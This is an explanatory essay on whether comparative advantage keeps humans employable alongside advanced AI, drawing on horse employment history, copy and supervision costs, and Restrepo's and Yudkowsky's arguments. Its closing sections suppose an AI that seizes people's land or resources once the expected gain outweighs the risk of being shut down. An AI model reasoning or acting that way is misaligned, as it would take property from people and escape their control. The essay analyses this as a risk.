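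### Why being worse at everything doesn't make you useless

Suppose a system can write 100 reports or clean 50 rooms in a day, while a person can write one report or clean five rooms. The system is a hundred times faster at writing reports and ten times faster at cleaning. But in the time it takes to clean one room, the system could write two reports, while the person could write only a fifth of one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cleaning, meaning that they give up less than the system does for each room they clean.

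Both benefit if the system gives between a fifth of a report and two reports for each room cleaned. Say they agree on one report per room, and the system needs five clean rooms.

| | The system ends the day with | The person ends the day with |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 90 reports and 5 clean rooms | 1 report |
| Trade | 95 reports and 5 clean rooms | 5 reports |

Together they have nine more reports than before, although neither has become better at anything. The economist David Ricardo used the same reasoning in the nineteenth century to explain trade between countries. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives an example with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Trade saves the more productive country one hour of work in 26 and the less productive one five hours in 50.

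The gain remains even if the system gets better. If it became a hundred times faster at both tasks, it would still give up two reports for each room it cleaned. If it improved only at cleaning, to 1,000 rooms a day, it would give up ten rooms for each report it wrote. The person would give up only five, so the person should switch to writing reports. *Learning more from horse employment history* reports that the economist Joel Mokyr and two colleagues called it "nonsensical" to predict that machines would have a comparative advantage over humans in all activities, because nobody can have a comparative advantage at everything.

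The weaker party may therefore still have something to offer a generally superior one. But Ricardo's reasoning shows only that some task is worth giving to the weaker party if three conditions hold, each of which can fail: they are there anyway, supervising them takes no time or resources, and they can't be robbed.

### What happened to the horses

For a long time, new technology created work for horses. A horse can tow about fifty times as much cargo on a canal as it can pull in a cart. This made transport cheaper, so people sent far more goods, and canals did not put horses out of work as some had expected. Railways destroyed the long-distance coach trade. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one by 1833. But trains also brought passengers and freight that horses carried the last few miles, and the number of horses working in English transport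 quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The internal combustion engine was different because it eventually replaced horses at nearly everything. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who wrote that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed". In the United States, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports almost 26 million horses and mules on farms in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958.

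These horses still had a comparative advantage. *Learning more from horse employment history* gives the example of a farmer with three acres to plough, one horse and one tractor. In a day, the horse can plough one acre or haul five ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and the tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up five ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up ten, so the horse's comparative advantage is in ploughing. If the horse ploughs one of the three acres, the tractor can haul ten more ton-miles for paying customers. But if those ten ton-miles bring in less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer does better without the horse.

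Feed got cheaper as tractors spread, and the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. But a horse also needs shelter, a vet and the farmer's time, and tractors did little to make those cheaper. Csorba cites a 1943 study in which replacing mules with tractors for certain operations cut running costs per acre by up to half.

Horses kept some farm jobs for decades after tractors arrived. A sales booklet from 1915 assured farmers that they would always need a few horses for light jobs. Early tractors were indeed too clumsy to weed between rows of growing crops, but a model that could do so came out in 1924. According to Csorba, about a third of American farms still used horses or mules for at least one day's work in 1956, but two-thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days that year. About 49% of the horses and mules that left farms in 1956 became animal food, mostly for dogs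 and cats. The niche jobs that Grace expects people to keep could likewise exist but support only a small part of the population.

*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) argues that people are unlikely to share the fate of horses. Horses can't use technology or own capital, while a person with better tools produces more. The people who own AI systems will also spend some of their gains on things that other people make. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* adds that humans are far from perfect substitutes for AI, but acknowledges that its case is not a mathematical deduction. Some buyers will also want a human specifically, for example in sport, entertainment and companionship. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* warns that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer horses than before cars, and that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

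Tools raise wages only if people with tools remain worth hiring. *Learning more from horse employment history* describes a toy model in which workers stay employed if the technology that assists them improves fast enough. If that technology improves by 1–2% a year while full automation improves by 10% or more, human labour eventually becomes obsolete in the model.

### The price of another copy

A computer program can be copied as often as the hardware allows, unlike a farmer's only tractor. Suppose the cleaning system cleans fifty rooms a day, costs $10 a day to run, and can be copied by anyone. Each room then costs 20 cents to clean, so the person, who cleans five a day, can't earn more than $1. Writing reports would pay only ten cents a day. Cleaning is therefore the person's better choice, but it doesn't pay enough to buy lunch.

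If hardware is scarce, however, the same person can earn a good living. Suppose every available copy could earn $2,000 a day working on fusion energy. Cleaning five rooms would take a tenth of a copy's day, worth $200, so its owner would be better off paying a person $150 to do it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a general version of this result for an economy in which computers could do all valuable work. In that economy, wages approach the value of what the computing power needed to replace the worker could otherwise produce.

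Restrepo's model gives more reason for hope than the horse comparison. Fortune (2026) reports that in the model average wages are higher than before if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, and that large parts of the labour market may not change because computers are used for more important work. Labour's share of national income still approaches zero, but that needn't mean lower pay. If output per worker rises from $200 to $20,000 a day while a worker's pay stays at $100, labour's share drops from 50% to 0.5%. The danger is that computing could become cheap enough to lower the floor under wages, as Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out.

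The hopeful result also holds only if land and energy, which people and machines both need, aren't scarce. A reader of *What About The Horses?* argued that the 100 watts it takes to run a human could instead run an AI that does the job much better. The comparison is even less favourable to people, because they need food, and crops rarely turn more than about 1% of sunlight into food. Feeding a person 100 watts therefore takes at least 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels on the same land, at 20% efficiency, would supply machines with 2,000 watts. If 2,000 watts of computing earns more than a person does, machines can outbid people for farmland.

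Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the whole planet. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and optimists suggest that a superintelligence could easily spare that much. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay, and he won't buy a biscuit for $77 if he can get one for less elsewhere. The argument applies to a machine that doesn't care about us at all. Because Earth's share is so small, even slight concern for people could be enough for a machine to leave us the sunlight, so its goals matter much more here than the value of our work.

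### The cost of supervision

Hiring someone takes time. The system in the example needs a tenth of its day, or 2 hours and 24 minutes, to clean five rooms. If explaining the job and checking the result takes longer than that, the system should clean the rooms itself, even if the person would work for nothing. If the system becomes a hundred times faster at both tasks, the person's comparative advantage stays the same, but the system can clean the five rooms in 86 seconds. Hiring the person then saves time only if explaining and checking take less than 86 seconds.

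A growing capability gap can therefore end trade without changing anyone's comparative advantage. The more capable system could spend less effort on managing workers by giving one set of instructions for months of work or by leaving supervision to a cheaper program. It would also have to allow for sabotage, because if one worker in a hundred is likely to smash the equipment, the damage may exceed a small gain from hiring all hundred.

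### When taking is cheaper than trading

In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal trade because each does better than it would alone, and either could refuse. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* describes a hypothetical dictator of England who conquers Portugal instead. The dictator should still have each country make what it is comparatively good at, because that produces the most cloth and wine. But the Portuguese may get none of it, because who benefits depends on the power to refuse, which they have lost.

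By this reasoning, horses never traded with anyone, because they couldn't refuse to work for their owners. This is compatible with Clark's explanation that their work no longer paid for their feed. A herd that owned its pasture could have stopped working in 1924 and gone on grazing. The horses were in danger because they depended on their work for food and owned no property. A person whose work had become worthless could live on rent from land or on shares in an AI company, as long as others respected their ownership.

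Property can also make its owner a target. If the person's plot could power a second copy of the system, the system would gain up to 100 more reports a day by seizing it, compared with five from the trade in clean rooms. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of the Americas, where the settlers could gain more from the land than from trading with the people who lived on it.

Laws and police can deter theft only if the risk outweighs the gain. Suppose that trade leaves the system with 95 reports a day, that seizing everyone's land would let it run 1,000 copies, which could write 100,000 a day, and that people would shut it down if it failed. A system that maximises its expected number of reports should try to seize the land whenever its chance of success is above about 0.1%. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that comparative advantage leads an AI to trade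 with people who are already protected, but gives no extra protection to those who aren't.

The same post explains why countries don't invade each other more often. Much of a modern country's wealth is in its infrastructure and its people's skills, which an invader would damage and could replace only slowly. An AI that depended on human engineers to keep its data centres running would have the same reason for restraint, even if it were strong enough to win a fight. That reason would weaken as machines learned to do more of the work themselves. People could bargain for lasting rights while they were still needed, but they would need some way to enforce the agreement afterwards.
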